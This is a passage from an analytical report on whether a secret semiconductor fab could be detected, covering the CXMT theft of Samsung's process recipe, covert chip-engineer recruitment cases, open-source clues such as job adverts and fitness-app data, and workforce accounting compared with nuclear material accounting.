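The CXMT prosecutions have revealed more detail, because one of the recruits has confessed. Jeon worked at Samsung for 28 years, mostly estimating what it would cost to equip a fab. An interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer made him an offer, and soon after joining CXMT in 2016 he helped present the plan for an 18-nanometre process to its executives. CXMT offered its Korean recruits at least double their salaries after tax, and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won (about $2 million), according to *"100% 삼성 것"* (채, 2026), an article based on reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

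CXMT tried to hide these people. Some were employed on paper by a fertiliser company that it had set up, and some travelled to Hefei through other Chinese cities. Executives used the code name Yellow Mountain for Samsung. Jeon admitted in court that staff were told to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that anyone arrested or stopped at the border was to send four hearts on WeChat.

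In a written statement, Jeon said that the company's former chief executive had pressed former Samsung staff to bring process data and threatened to report them to the South Korean government, according to 채 (2026), in *중국 반도체 회사에 스카웃된 삼성 출신 한국인의 폭로*. Recruits who have already broken their own country's law have a strong reason to stay silent.

The case centres on a process recipe plan, a document that lists every manufacturing step with its machine and settings. CXMT's first version was poor. Prosecutors say the plan grew from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a Korean specialist in ion implantation, the step that fires charged atoms into the wafer. Investigators also found that Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre process, had copied details of it by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before he resigned. After he joined CXMT, the company completed the plan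 quickly and hardly changed the order of the steps again.

The defendants disagree about whether CXMT needed the stolen notes. Most say they did not know of any theft and that former Samsung engineers had pooled their experience. Jeon said at his first trial that engineers could rebuild such a plan from memory, then told the appeal court that this was impossible. Although he had an interest in pleasing the court by then, his second answer is more plausible because the plan had 615 steps, with settings for each. If that answer is right, a secret fab needs documents as well as people, and copying documents exposes recruits to the kind of monitoring that caught Chen.

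Jeon also explained how he had become certain that the plan was Samsung's. In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won worth of machines at once, and he reasoned that no company would do this without a recipe it knew would work. He maintained that he knew nothing about 18-nanometre technology, but he knew enough about equipment budgets to infer something his employer wanted to hide.

The authorities discovered the theft by accident in 2022, while investigating a different leak, of Korean technology for machines that deposit thin films. Kim, who had been CXMT's first head of development, was a suspect in that case. They searched a server and found a presentation containing photographs of Samsung's recipe plan. Park, who was in China, complained to Jeon that Kim had taken pictures after being told not to. Park then disappeared, and Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

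An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years in prison and fined him 200 million won, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a rehearing because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. Jeon was sentenced to seven years in April 2026. On 22 October the Seoul High Court reduced this to five, partly because he had not worked directly on development and was testifying in other CXMT cases. Prosecutors have also charged three members of CXMT's second development team, who allegedly earned three to five times their Samsung salaries.

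Smaller cases have followed other routes. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, while looking for a job with them (Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). In December the head of a large law firm faced an arrest hearing over a leak from Semes, a Samsung subsidiary. Investigators suspect him because he ran a chip company with a former Samsung employee, and he denies the allegation (박 (2026), in *로펌 대표까지 반도체 기술유출 의혹이라니*).

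South Korean prosecutors bring most such cases under a law that protects industrial technology. A new espionage offence, in force since 13 September 2026, carries at least three years in prison for passing state secrets to any foreign country. The old law covered only enemy states. It is unclear whether the new offence would have applied to CXMT, because it does not mention foreign companies or the "national core technologies" that the industrial law protects. A bill now in parliament would add both and raise the minimum sentence to ten years.

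### How long recruitment went undetected

The dates in these cases roughly show how quickly investigators find covert hiring. The table includes two operations not yet described. Prosecutors say that Pete Lau, the founder of the phone maker OnePlus, ran an unauthorised software research office with more than 70 engineers, and a court document from November 2025 revealed a warrant for his arrest. A co-founder of Xiaomi, another phone maker, allegedly had a chip team of more than two dozen engineers set up in Taiwan. Courts convicted two former Xiaomi executives over it in 2024.

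| Operation | Alleged start | Known action by authorities | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus research office | 2014 | Warrant revealed in 2025 | Up to 11 years |
| Naura | 2016 | Investigation in 2024 | 8 years |
| Fuzhou Sinoregal | 2016 | Investigation in 2023 | 7 years |
| Canaan | 2017 | Investigation in 2024 | 7 years |
| CXMT's Samsung recipe | 2016 | Evidence found in 2022 | 6 years |
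| Xiaomi chip team | 2019 | Convictions in 2024 | Up to 5 years |
| Novosense | 2021 | Case made public in 2025 | 4 years |
| Bitmain | 2018 | Raids in 2021 | 3 years |

Some of these gaps make detection look slower than it would be now, because Taiwan had no task force before 2020. If the count starts in 2020, investigators took about three years to reach Fuzhou Sinoregal and four to reach Naura and Canaan. Novosense allegedly opened its office when the task force was already active, and the office still operated for about four years before it was found. If investigators found a secret fab as quickly as they found these offices, a fab that took five years to build and bring into production might be discovered before it made many chips. But the table includes only operations that were found, and any that are still running undetected would lengthen the average.

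Chance played a large part in the two well-documented discoveries, since investigators found both Chen and the CXMT recipe while looking into something else. This is encouraging for detection, because a large project has many employees who could become involved in an unrelated inquiry. TSMC also caught the copied documents through its own monitoring. Anyone could see Bitmain's job adverts, and Gongjin, a Chinese maker of networking equipment, was refused a permit before it allegedly returned with a Japanese national as its representative.

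None of the published accounts credits an engineer with volunteering information before a raid. This is weak evidence that engineers stay silent, because investigators may be protecting informants. Jeon talked only after his arrest, and he denied everything throughout his first trial.

### Why the number of missed cases is unknown

Taiwan's 166 investigations and the conviction rate among them don't show how many covert operations the bureau never noticed. The total number of operations could be 200 or 1,000. Raids have become less common since 2021, and Edwards adds that the bureau has not released enough detail to show whether this is because there are fewer violations or fewer searches.

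Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from two independent searches. Suppose tax inspectors found 60 illegal offices, employers' complaints exposed 50, and 20 were on both lists. The complaints would then have exposed a third of the offices the inspectors found. If they exposed a third of all offices, the total would be about 150, with 90 found and 60 still hidden. Outsiders cannot make this calculation for Taiwan because its published figures do not break cases down by how they were exposed. The estimate would probably be too low anyway, because an office careful enough to escape tax inspectors is also likely to escape employers' notice.

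The cases also differ from a secret fab because the companies concealed who was hiring, or where a recipe came from, but not the existence of a factory. SMIC, Naura and Xiaomi are well known, and CXMT sells its memory chips openly. Of the 36 Taiwanese convictions that Rest of World found, 33 involved research or chip design. A designer can work from an office in Hsinchu and send files to China, but a process engineer has to go to the machines. Going there leaves travel records and an absence that former colleagues will notice, though it also puts the engineer out of reach of the police at home.

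The size of the recruited teams is less reassuring, because some have been about as large as the engineering staff a small fab would need. The minimum crew of about 340 estimated earlier includes 102 process, equipment and yield engineers. According to the Taipei Times, Tongfang, which is owned by the state company that oversees China's military nuclear programmes, allegedly used a Taiwanese front company to hire a research team of nearly 100 people. Bitmain recruited 200 people in a single year, about twice the number of engineers in the minimum crew, but they were designers and could not have run a fab.

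Foreign recruitment may also become less necessary. Hui He told Rest of World that Chinese poaching had slowed over the past three to five years, partly because of stricter rules and partly because China now has more chip engineers of its own. A secret Chinese fab could hire experienced people from SMIC or CXMT, leaving Taiwanese and South Korean police with no foreign recruitment to investigate. A country with no chip industry would still have to hire abroad, probably for years, and would be more exposed to investigations like these.

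## Can job adverts and workers' digital traces reveal a hidden fab?

A government that suspects there is a secret fab in another country can study that country's job adverts, career profiles and company records from abroad, though it can't raid offices and question staff there as Taiwanese investigators can at home. If the country has many legal chip plants, this will usually produce a list of suspicious places, most of them innocent. The method works better against a country with no chip industry, where almost any gathering of fab engineers needs an explanation.

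### From adverts to suspects

Analysts begin by collecting records. A job advert gives a skill, a town and a date. A CV or online profile gives a person's earlier employers, and a company registration gives owners, capital and an address. Patents and papers link names to employers. *Global Mobile Inventors* (Bahar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) uses patents alone to trace 691,325 moves by inventors between countries since 1976, in all technologies. Technicians rarely patent anything, so patents mostly cover researchers and senior engineers.

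The analysts then match records that refer to the same person or firm, and look for places with the mix of engineers and technicians that, according to CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, distinguishes fabs. While a single new etching engineer in a town would not suggest a fab, twenty engineers for etching, film deposition and lithography could, if they were hired in the same year as technicians for toxic gases and very pure water.

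Most such clusters have an innocent explanation, so the analysts rule out declared fabs, display factories, university laboratories and toolmakers' service offices. They pass the remaining clusters to people who can check them by other means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same order of work for hidden data centres, with open sources and satellite images to identify suspect sites and inspections to confirm or clear them.

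Anyone looking for a hidden fab has a lot of material to sift through. Researchers published more than 100,000 papers on semiconductors in 2024, according to NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), and 44 per cent of them came from China, or about 120 a day. American Affairs estimates that Huawei's chip network has roughly 2,000 companies, with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. Software can do most of the reading, but innocent companies can still look like a secret fab.

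### Which skills point to a leading-edge fab

Most of the skills used in a leading-edge fab are also in demand elsewhere. The table sorts some of them by how much an analyst could learn from them.

| Skill | Who else needs it | Value as a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom work, very pure water, toxic gases | Display, solar and older chip plants | Very weak |
| Plasma etching, chemical vapour deposition | Display, solar and older chip plants | Weak |
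| Polishing wafers flat between layers | Chip plants of most generations | Suggests a chip plant, but not its age |
| Exposing one layer several times with deep-ultraviolet machines | Memory plants | Fairly strong |
| Building the fin-shaped or stacked transistors of advanced processors | Declared advanced fabs, research laboratories | Strong |
| EUV lithography | ASML, its suppliers and customers, research laboratories | Strong |

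EUV experience is rare because only ASML sells the machines. Chinese toolmakers can now supply equipment for most other major steps, including deposition, etching and cleaning, according to a Nikkei report that TrendForce summarises. But a secret fab that used older lithography machines would not need anyone with EUV experience. It would need people who can line up repeated exposures, but legal memory plants need them too. An employer can also advertise for a lithography engineer without mentioning the revealing skills. The rarer skills are therefore more likely to appear in the career histories of the people hired than in the adverts.

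Economists have already tracked such careers on a large scale. In *When Protectionism Kills Talent*, Canayaz, Erel and Gurun (2024) used employment records that the data firm Revelio Labs had gathered from public sources by March 2023. The records included the past jobs, education and location of 1.6 million working people with chipmaking skills. The economists used them to measure how American trade policy had affected hiring, but a search for secret fabs would need the same kind of data.

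Their results show two problems with this use. First, only 72,512 of the 680,602 people in the United States with these skills, or 11 per cent, worked in semiconductor manufacturing itself. The rest included software developers, university staff and people who make medical instruments. Second, the list of skills was broad enough to include Autosar, a standard for car software.

The other problem is that the data have the poorest coverage in the places where a secret fab is most likely. Canayaz and colleagues counted about 119,000 Intel employees in 2022, close to the company's public figure, so the data are nearly complete for some American firms. But they found only 28,664 people with chipmaking skills in all of China and 16,312 in Taiwan, while Intel alone had 29,178. TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, did not make their list of the top 25 employers, so they found fewer than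 4,693 such people there.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one of the 2,000 companies in Huawei's network is running a secret fab, and that analysts screen all of them for suspicious job adverts. The screen has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the real fab and a 5 per cent chance of flagging any innocent company. It will flag about 100 innocent companies, so the chance that a particular flagged company has the fab is less than 1 per cent.

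The analysts can then apply more tests to the companies on the list. The table assumes that every test has the same error rates and that the tests' errors are independent.

| Tests passed | Chance that the real fab is still listed | Innocent companies still listed | Chance that a listed company has the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | 80% | 100 | 0.8% |
| Plus employees' past careers | 64% | 5 | 11% |
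| Plus satellite images | 51% | 0.25 | 67% |

After three tests the list is almost empty, but there is a 49 per cent chance that the analysts have discarded the real fab. If a treaty allowed half a dozen inspections, they would do better to stop after the second test and visit every candidate still on the list.

Real searches would go worse than this example. A display factory recruits like a fab, hires from fabs and looks much like one from above, so the same innocent company could pass all three tests. The example also assumes that a secret fab exists. If the analysts thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of one in the network, a company that passed all three tests would have a 17 per cent chance of running it.

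People who know a field well also struggle to pick out the relevant specialists. American programmes once tried to find weapons scientists who might sell their knowledge, but at least half of the programmes' resources went to people with no relevant skills (*Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, The Diplomat, 2011). Staff had taken shortcuts, partly because they wanted to show results.

### A Shanghai address

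The best recent example from the chip industry began with a tip. On 27 July 2026 the news site The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion lithography machines, the advanced kind of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine. The next day Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing a source who also said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from two other lithography firms, one of them a start-up called Yuliangsheng.

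Aishengna had no website and had published nothing about its work. Reuters found in corporate records that it was founded in August 2023 and had 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital and two state-owned shareholders. Corporate and recruitment records listed Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address in Shanghai. This supported the source's account of a merger, but a shared address alone would prove little because unrelated firms often rent space in the same building.

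By then Aishengna had existed for almost three years, and no news organisation had publicly connected it with the machines. Reporters needed a human source to tell them which company to look up, even though a billion-dollar company with two state shareholders and no website sounds suspicious in hindsight. Once they had a name, they could check part of the story against the records within a day.

### Running watches and flashcards

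Workers also leave traces that have nothing to do with their employer. In January 2018 an analyst, Nathan Ruser, noticed bright patches in remote parts of Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq on a world map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava. The patches came from American and allied soldiers jogging around bases that the US government had never acknowledged (Marathon Handbook's *A Morning Jog Just Gave Away a French Aircraft Carrier’s Secret Location*).

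The soldiers stood out because hardly anyone else nearby used the app. A fab worker jogging around an industrial district of Shanghai would be one runner among thousands. A Chinese worker would also be more likely to use a Chinese app, and the state could order the app's operator to hide a location.

Fitness data can reveal more about a site that outsiders already know about. Nilsson-Julien (2025) reports that Le Monde found French nuclear submarine crews sharing their runs at the Île Longue base in Brittany. When crew members stopped posting, an observer could infer that a submarine had left on patrol (The EurAsian Times, *French Nuclear Submarine’s Stealth Mode Blown Away*). The base has about 2,000 military staff, and more than 450 Strava users were active there over ten years, according to Deccan Herald. At a fab, if a group of users all stopped posting during the same 12-hour shifts,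 this could show when the plant began running day and night.

Soldiers' own study aids gave away more detail. American troops who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe had to memorise technical terms and procedures, and between 2013 and 2021 some of them put the answers on public flashcard sites. The cards exposed details such as the locations of weapons, the positions of cameras and the secret words for signalling duress (NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*). One set of 70 cards covered Volkel, a Dutch air base. Foeke Postma of the investigative group Bellingcat found cards from all six European bases that reportedly store American nuclear weapons (Space War's *Nuclear flash cards*), and could often match the users' names and pictures to LinkedIn profiles (Overt Defense's *Classified US Military Information Exposed Through Online Flash Cards* (2021)).

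New fab technicians also have a lot to memorise, including machine names, alarm codes and gas procedures. But Postma searched for nuclear jargon together with the names of bases already reported to hold the weapons, according to Vice's *US Military Personnel Spilled Nuclear Secrets in Online Flashcards*. Someone searching for a secret fab would know the jargon but not the site's name, and technicians at every legal fab use the same jargon.

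### Counting cars at Natanz, and phones in Wuhan

Two Stanford students, Arelena Shala and Katharine Leede, tracked the workforce at an underground site near Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment complex, by using software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. They used the images to date the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, and found that the number of vehicles rose nine-fold over the next three months (CISAC's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*).

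They did not use phone-location data. Their adviser, Allison Puccioni, mentioned telephone data only as a source that analysts might combine with images in future, according to Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory*. The cars had shown when builders arrived but were a poor guide to when they would finish. In 2021 Puccioni expected the plant to begin work in 18 months to two years. That was probably too early, because construction at the mountain was still speeding up in October 2025, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026).

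The same method would work better during a fab's construction, which brings in thousands of workers, than during its operation. The minimum crew of about 340 estimated earlier would put roughly 190 people on site by day and fewer than 40 at night, which would not look unusual at an ordinary factory.

Phones could in principle show where those people live and where they worked before. Lewis notes in *Civil Data* that phones already report their position and speed to mapping software. But such analysis can go badly wrong. In a 2020 report, a unit of the defence contractor Sierra Nevada noted that phones had stopped appearing at a virology laboratory in Wuhan for 18 days in October 2019, and concluded that a dangerous accident had closed it.

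The analysts had data from at most seven phones, and from two or fewer in most months. The gap overlapped a national holiday, and satellite images from the period showed cars in the laboratory's car park. The analysts probably mistook road construction for emergency roadblocks. The Daily Beast's *Busted* (2020) set out these errors with help from Lewis, who noted that the same phones had also been absent in the spring of 2019. A secret fab that banned phones would produce equally thin data, and analysts who expected to find a fab might read too much into it.

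### What hiding the traces costs

A state that knows about these methods can remove many of the traces. It can staff the hidden fab with workers transferred from a declared one, which requires no adverts and leaves their profiles accurate enough to avoid suspicion. But the declared fab's output may suffer when its best yield engineers leave.

Even a state with no declared fab can recruit through personal contacts instead of adverts, but this tells more people about the project. If one engineer in three accepts, a fab that needs 100 experienced engineers must approach 300, and the 200 who refuse will know that someone is hiring. Recruiters can describe the job vaguely, but experienced people may then be less willing to take it.

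Aliases protect workers whose names an analyst might search for. Reuters reported in December 2025 that recruits to a secret lithography project in Shenzhen had received false identity documents. But an engineer working under a false name can't easily ring a former colleague or a toolmaker for advice, a serious loss in work that depends so much on experience.

Phone bans are easy to impose, but people find ways around them. Île Longue banned mobile phones, but its sailors shared their runs from smartwatches (teiss' *Strava app leak compromises security at French nuclear submarine base*). Publicity didn't stop the sharing either. Years after the first warnings, Le Monde identified 18,599 Strava users at around 100 French military sites, and one naval officer gave away the position of an aircraft carrier (The European Conservative's *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel*). A ban also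 does nothing about the traces from phones that workers leave at home or switch off at the gate every morning.

Deleting engineers' online profiles may make a secret fab easier to detect. Data firms keep old copies of profiles, so an analyst can compare copies from different dates and list everyone who has disappeared. A careful state would tell its engineers to leave their profiles alone, because a man still listed at SMIC three years after leaving looks like anyone else who hasn't updated his profile.

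### When experts go quiet

In the classic case of noticing a disappearance, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about nuclear fission, a subject on which physicists had been publishing eagerly in 1939. He correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret (Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). It is uncertain whether the letter did much to start the Soviet bomb project, but Igor Golovin, who worked on the project, thought it may have played some role.

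American physicists had created the silence themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, tried in 1939 to persuade his colleagues to hold back results that might help Germany, but failed when a French team insisted on publishing. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he was withholding the sensitive ones, almost two years before Flerov's letter.

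The censorship still helped the Americans. They had withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a secret existed, but not what the papers contained or how large the work had become. Silence at a chip company might likewise suggest a secret project without showing whether it was a fab, a new machine or a military radar.

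Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, had more success by tracking people. In a recording held by the American Institute of Physics, he recalls that British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out about German atomic research. He suggested following certain scientists, starting with Werner Heisenberg. The reply was that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that nobody had a record of him leaving the country. Peierls was horrified and began doing his own research.

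Each semester, a German journal listed the physics lectures at every university. Peierls thought the lists were hard to fake, because people in a university town would notice if a listed professor was not teaching. Nearly all the German physicists were lecturing in their usual places on their usual subjects, but Heisenberg was not. A student in Leipzig had also thanked another professor for help with a thesis on a topic that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something" but that Germany had "no crash program". He said similar lists from Britain or the United States would have looked very different.

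The same approach could work today if analysts watched a small enough group. Suppose 5,000 chip researchers publish every year and 10 per cent normally stop publishing because they retire, are promoted or change jobs. If a secret project took 50 of them, about 545 would stop instead of 500, which analysts could easily mistake for normal variation. If all 50 came from a specialism with 200 researchers, about 65 would stop instead of 20, and their colleagues at conferences would probably notice before the analysts did.

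A state can hide its experts' silence by having them publish old results under their own names. Heisenberg gave a formal lecture in Vienna during the war, and Peierls found nothing new in it. Szilard foresaw that enforced silence would stop young physicists from making their names by publishing, and suggested extra pay for them. Fab engineers would need less persuasion to stay silent, since many publish little anyway. An analyst looking for them would have to rely on job changes, conference attendance and the memories of former colleagues.

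Peierls could rule out a large German programme because he knew who the important physicists were and could tell that most of them were doing their normal work. Nobody outside China has a comparable list of Chinese process engineers.

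## Can counting specialists put a ceiling on secret chip production?

Even without a list of names, a government that knew how many chip specialists a country had and where nearly all of them worked could use the number left over to estimate the maximum size of any secret fab. This method, called workforce accounting, might rule out a secret fab in a country with a few thousand specialists. But China's chip industry employs more than half a million people, so a 1 per cent error in the total would exceed the combined staff of 15 small fabs.

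### The equation

The ceiling is a subtraction followed by a division:

undeclared capacity ≤ (S − D − E) / m

S is the number of qualified specialists in the country, D is the number who work in declared fabs, and E is the number in other confirmed jobs. m is the number of specialists a fab needs for each unit of output, such as 1,000 wafer starts a month. Suppose a country has 10,000 specialists, with 7,000 in declared fabs and 2,400 in other confirmed jobs. If a fab needs 150 specialists for every 1,000 wafer starts a month, the remaining 600 could handle at most 4,000 a month.

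This is a true ceiling only if m is the lowest ratio at which any fab could run. The figure of 150 is roughly TSMC's ratio in Arizona. At TSMC's company-wide ratio of about 72, the same 600 people could handle about 8,300.

A fab also needs a minimum crew, estimated earlier at about 340 people, or perhaps 200 with very lean staffing. If only 100 people were unaccounted for, the equation would give a ceiling of nearly 1,400 wafer starts a month, but 100 people would be too few to run a fab.

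### Staffing 100,000 accelerators a year

Suppose a state wants to make 100,000 AI accelerators a year. Assume, for illustration, that each wafer yields 30 good large dies (a die is the piece of the wafer that carries one chip) and that each accelerator uses two. Each wafer then provides enough dies for 15 accelerators, so the state needs about 6,700 wafers a year, or about 560 wafer starts a month.

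That is a very small fab. At the end of 2024, SMIC alone could process 948,000 200-millimetre wafers a month (Laoyaoba's *全年营收破80亿美元!中芯国际稳居全球纯晶圆代工企业第二*). By area, this equals about 420,000 of the newer 300-millimetre wafers, so the secret fab would add 0.13 per cent to SMIC's capacity.

At TSMC's two ratios, 560 wafer starts a month would take between 40 and 84 people. The minimum crew is at least four times as large, so it determines the headcount, and the assumptions about yield matter little. If only 12 dies per wafer worked, the fab would need about 1,400 wafer starts a month and a crew somewhat larger than 340. For the same reason, a headcount is a poor guide to output. With 30 good dies per wafer, the crew of 340 could make 100,000 accelerators a year, or 180,000 if it started 1,000 wafers a month.

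### How many chip workers does China have?

Simon (2023), in *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, gives the best public headcount, 541,000 people in the industry by 2021. The paper also gives an estimate that the industry would need 789,000 in 2024, but that is a forecast of demand, so it may include jobs that nobody filled.

The share who work in manufacturing is harder to establish. Simon's figure of 24 to 29 per cent is a share of companies, not workers. JW Insights, a Chinese consultancy, forecast that the industry would need 744,500 people in 2022, including 264,300 in manufacturing, or about 36 per cent. Applying that share to the 2021 headcount gives roughly 190,000 manufacturing workers. This estimate applies a forecast share to an actual headcount, but it is probably the best available.

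Other published figures are hard to reconcile with this estimate. Li, in *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals*, reports that China's 135 listed semiconductor companies had 266,000 manufacturing personnel in 2021, well above the estimate for the whole country. Li's figure may be higher because it includes packaging plants and makers of equipment and electronic components.

The totals conflict too. Wu's *IC Design White Paper (4)* cites a Chinese count of 221,000 people in chip design in 2021, of whom only 55 per cent were design engineers. Subtracting all 221,000 from the national total leaves 320,000 for the rest of the industry. Yet the listed companies in Li's data had about 358,000 employees outside the design sector, a discrepancy of 38,000 people, which is enough to staff more than a hundred secret fabs.

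Open countries have the same problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts about 342,000 direct chip jobs in the United States, according to Huxiu's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026). CSET gives 236,000 for 2023, but counts only people who make chips or chipmaking machines. Both figures may be right, so a treaty would have to specify one definition before anyone could calculate S.

Local counts could narrow the search. Shanghai has 40 per cent of China's chip talent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Integrated circuit* (2025), which would be more than 200,000 people if the national total is still what it was in 2021. Hefei, where CXMT is based, had 32,000 chip workers at 458 companies in 2023 (JW Insights). A secret crew would be about 1 per cent of Hefei's chip workforce but less than 0.2 per cent of Shanghai's. Local totals also change as people move. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese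 trade paper, reports a steady flow of chip workers from Xi'an, Chengdu and Wuhan to Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

### What a small error can hide

The table shows how many people a 3 per cent error in S would cover. The last row is a hypothetical country.

| Workforce | Size | People within a 3% error | Crews of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's whole chip industry | 541,000 | 16,230 | 48 |
| China's chip manufacturing | 190,000 | 5,700 | 17 |
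| Hefei's chip industry | 32,000 | 960 | 3 |
| A country with a small chip industry | 2,000 | 60 | 0.2 |

A state could not safely hide as many specialists as the inspectors' margin of error, because it would not know whether their estimate was too high or too low. The US National Academies work through the same problem for nuclear material in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. Suppose a state has 100 tonnes and inspectors can estimate the stock to within 2 tonnes. If the state hides 0.4 tonnes, a fifth of the uncertainty, it has a 94 per cent chance of escaping statistical detection, but that chance falls to about 50 per cent if it hides the full 2 tonnes.

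By the same arithmetic, a 3 per cent uncertainty in China's manufacturing workforce would let the state hide about 1,140 people, enough for three crews, with little risk of detection. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing one missing crew, inspectors would need to know the total to within about 185 people, or 0.1 per cent, even if they knew D and E exactly.

### Why uranium is easier to count

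Nuclear inspectors can check their totals against physical measurements. In the National Academies' example, an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. It produces 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, containing 3.6 kilograms of the isotope, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, containing the other 3.5. If the outputs contain much less of the isotope than the input, some is missing. Inspectors can also measure impurities in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has ever made, reportedly to within 2 per cent. Counts of specialists can't be checked this way, because no physical measurement shows where an engineer has worked for the past three years.

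Even so, nuclear accounts have large gaps. The American government cannot account for 2.8 tonnes of the plutonium in its records, or 2.5 per cent of all it produced or acquired. The National Academies estimated that the uncertainty for any country would be at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. They judged that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons from statistical detection, and that Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen. India, Israel and Pakistan, with much smaller stocks, could hide enough for one or two at most.

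South Africa was an unusually favourable case. After dismantling its six weapons, it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its production records and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors interview them. The inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day and found no sign of missing uranium, but the remaining uncertainty was nearly 25 kilograms, which was about 5 per cent of the declared stock and close to the amount the agency treats as enough for a first weapon.

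These limits apply to material that already exists. To detect secret production, the National Academies relied on satellites, environmental samples and people who might talk. They thought that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred workers, and noted that South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed 1,000 people overall but never more than 300 at once. They used these numbers to argue that someone might expose a secret programme, and did not try to calculate its maximum output from them.

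A perfect staff list from every declared fab would show how many specialists work at those fabs, but not how many work at secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a similar gap in early nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

### People who move, retire or hold two jobs

A state can also train new specialists. Simon reports that about 210,000 students graduated in chip-related subjects in China in 2020, and that fewer than 14 per cent of them joined the industry. That left some 180,000 people from a single year who had relevant degrees but worked elsewhere. Engineers new to the industry typically need one or two years of extra training, according to an American government survey cited by CSET. A state could draw on these graduates without changing S if S includes only current chip workers,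 but if S includes every graduate, E has to cover hundreds of thousands of people in unrelated work.

Experienced workers also change jobs. During China's hiring boom, start-ups drew process engineers into chip design with high salaries (DIGITIMES), and those engineers could return to a fab. About 18 per cent of workers in China's chip industry left their jobs in 2022, and three-quarters of them had more than five years' experience. At that rate, a workforce of 541,000 would have about 97,000 departures a year. If each person took a month to appear in a new employer's records, about 8,100 people would be missing from the count at any moment.

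Social-insurance records can help with part of the count. Analysts used them to see that Zeku, a Chinese chip designer, grew from more than 1,700 employees in 2021 to more than 2,500 in 2022. But the state runs the insurance system and could register a secret fab's staff under another employer.

Retirees keep their skills but drop out of many employment records. If 1 per cent of China's 190,000 manufacturing workers retired each year, about 9,500 would have left within the past five years, enough for 28 crews. Returnees who learned the trade in Taiwan or South Korea may never have appeared in China's figures, so inspectors would need help from the countries they left.

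The equation assumes that each person does one job, so double employment undermines it. If 1,700 people at a declared fab spent one day in five at a hidden one, they would supply as much labour as 340 full-time workers. Inspectors could confirm that all 1,700 were on the declared fab's staff and find nobody missing. But the hidden fab would be harder to keep secret, since five times as many people would know about it.

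A state could also inflate D by listing one person at two declared fabs. SMIC has two fabs joined by an automated bridge that carries wafers between them, and SemiAnalysis notes that they work as one plant but are legally separate. Someone who worked in both could appear on both staff lists, which would hide the absence of another engineer. Normal staffing varies too much for inspectors to catch this reliably by looking for fabs with too many staff for their output. At TSMC's two ratios, a fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month might have between 1,440 and 3,000 employees, so 340 extra names would not stand out.

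### Counting only the people who are hard to replace

Relatively few people have brought an advanced process into production, so inspectors could try to account for each one by name.

Counting all engineers would be too broad. Scientists and engineers make up 39 per cent of the American fabrication workforce, according to CSET. If China's share were similar, it would have about 75,000 scientists and engineers, and the 102 process, equipment and yield engineers in the minimum crew would be 0.14 per cent of them. Those 102 would be no easier to notice than 340 people among 190,000.

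SMIC's research staff, who numbered 2,330 in 2024, are a better stand-in for the scarce group. The crew's 102 engineers would be 4.4 per cent of them, and its 30 specialists in yield and in fitting the steps together would be 1.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because many of SMIC's researchers work on older processes and other Chinese companies also have experts. But inspectors could plausibly account for 99 per cent of a few thousand named people, which they could not do for 190,000.

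People within a specialism often have a sense of how small it is. An employee of a listed AI chip company told Yicai for *芯片人才市场“两头难”* (2026) that only 200 to 300 people in China were qualified to lead the design of large AI processors made from several dies. This estimate covers designers, not process engineers. Its range of 100 people is also about as large as the entire engineering staff of the minimum crew, so inspectors would need the specialists' names as well as an estimate of their number.

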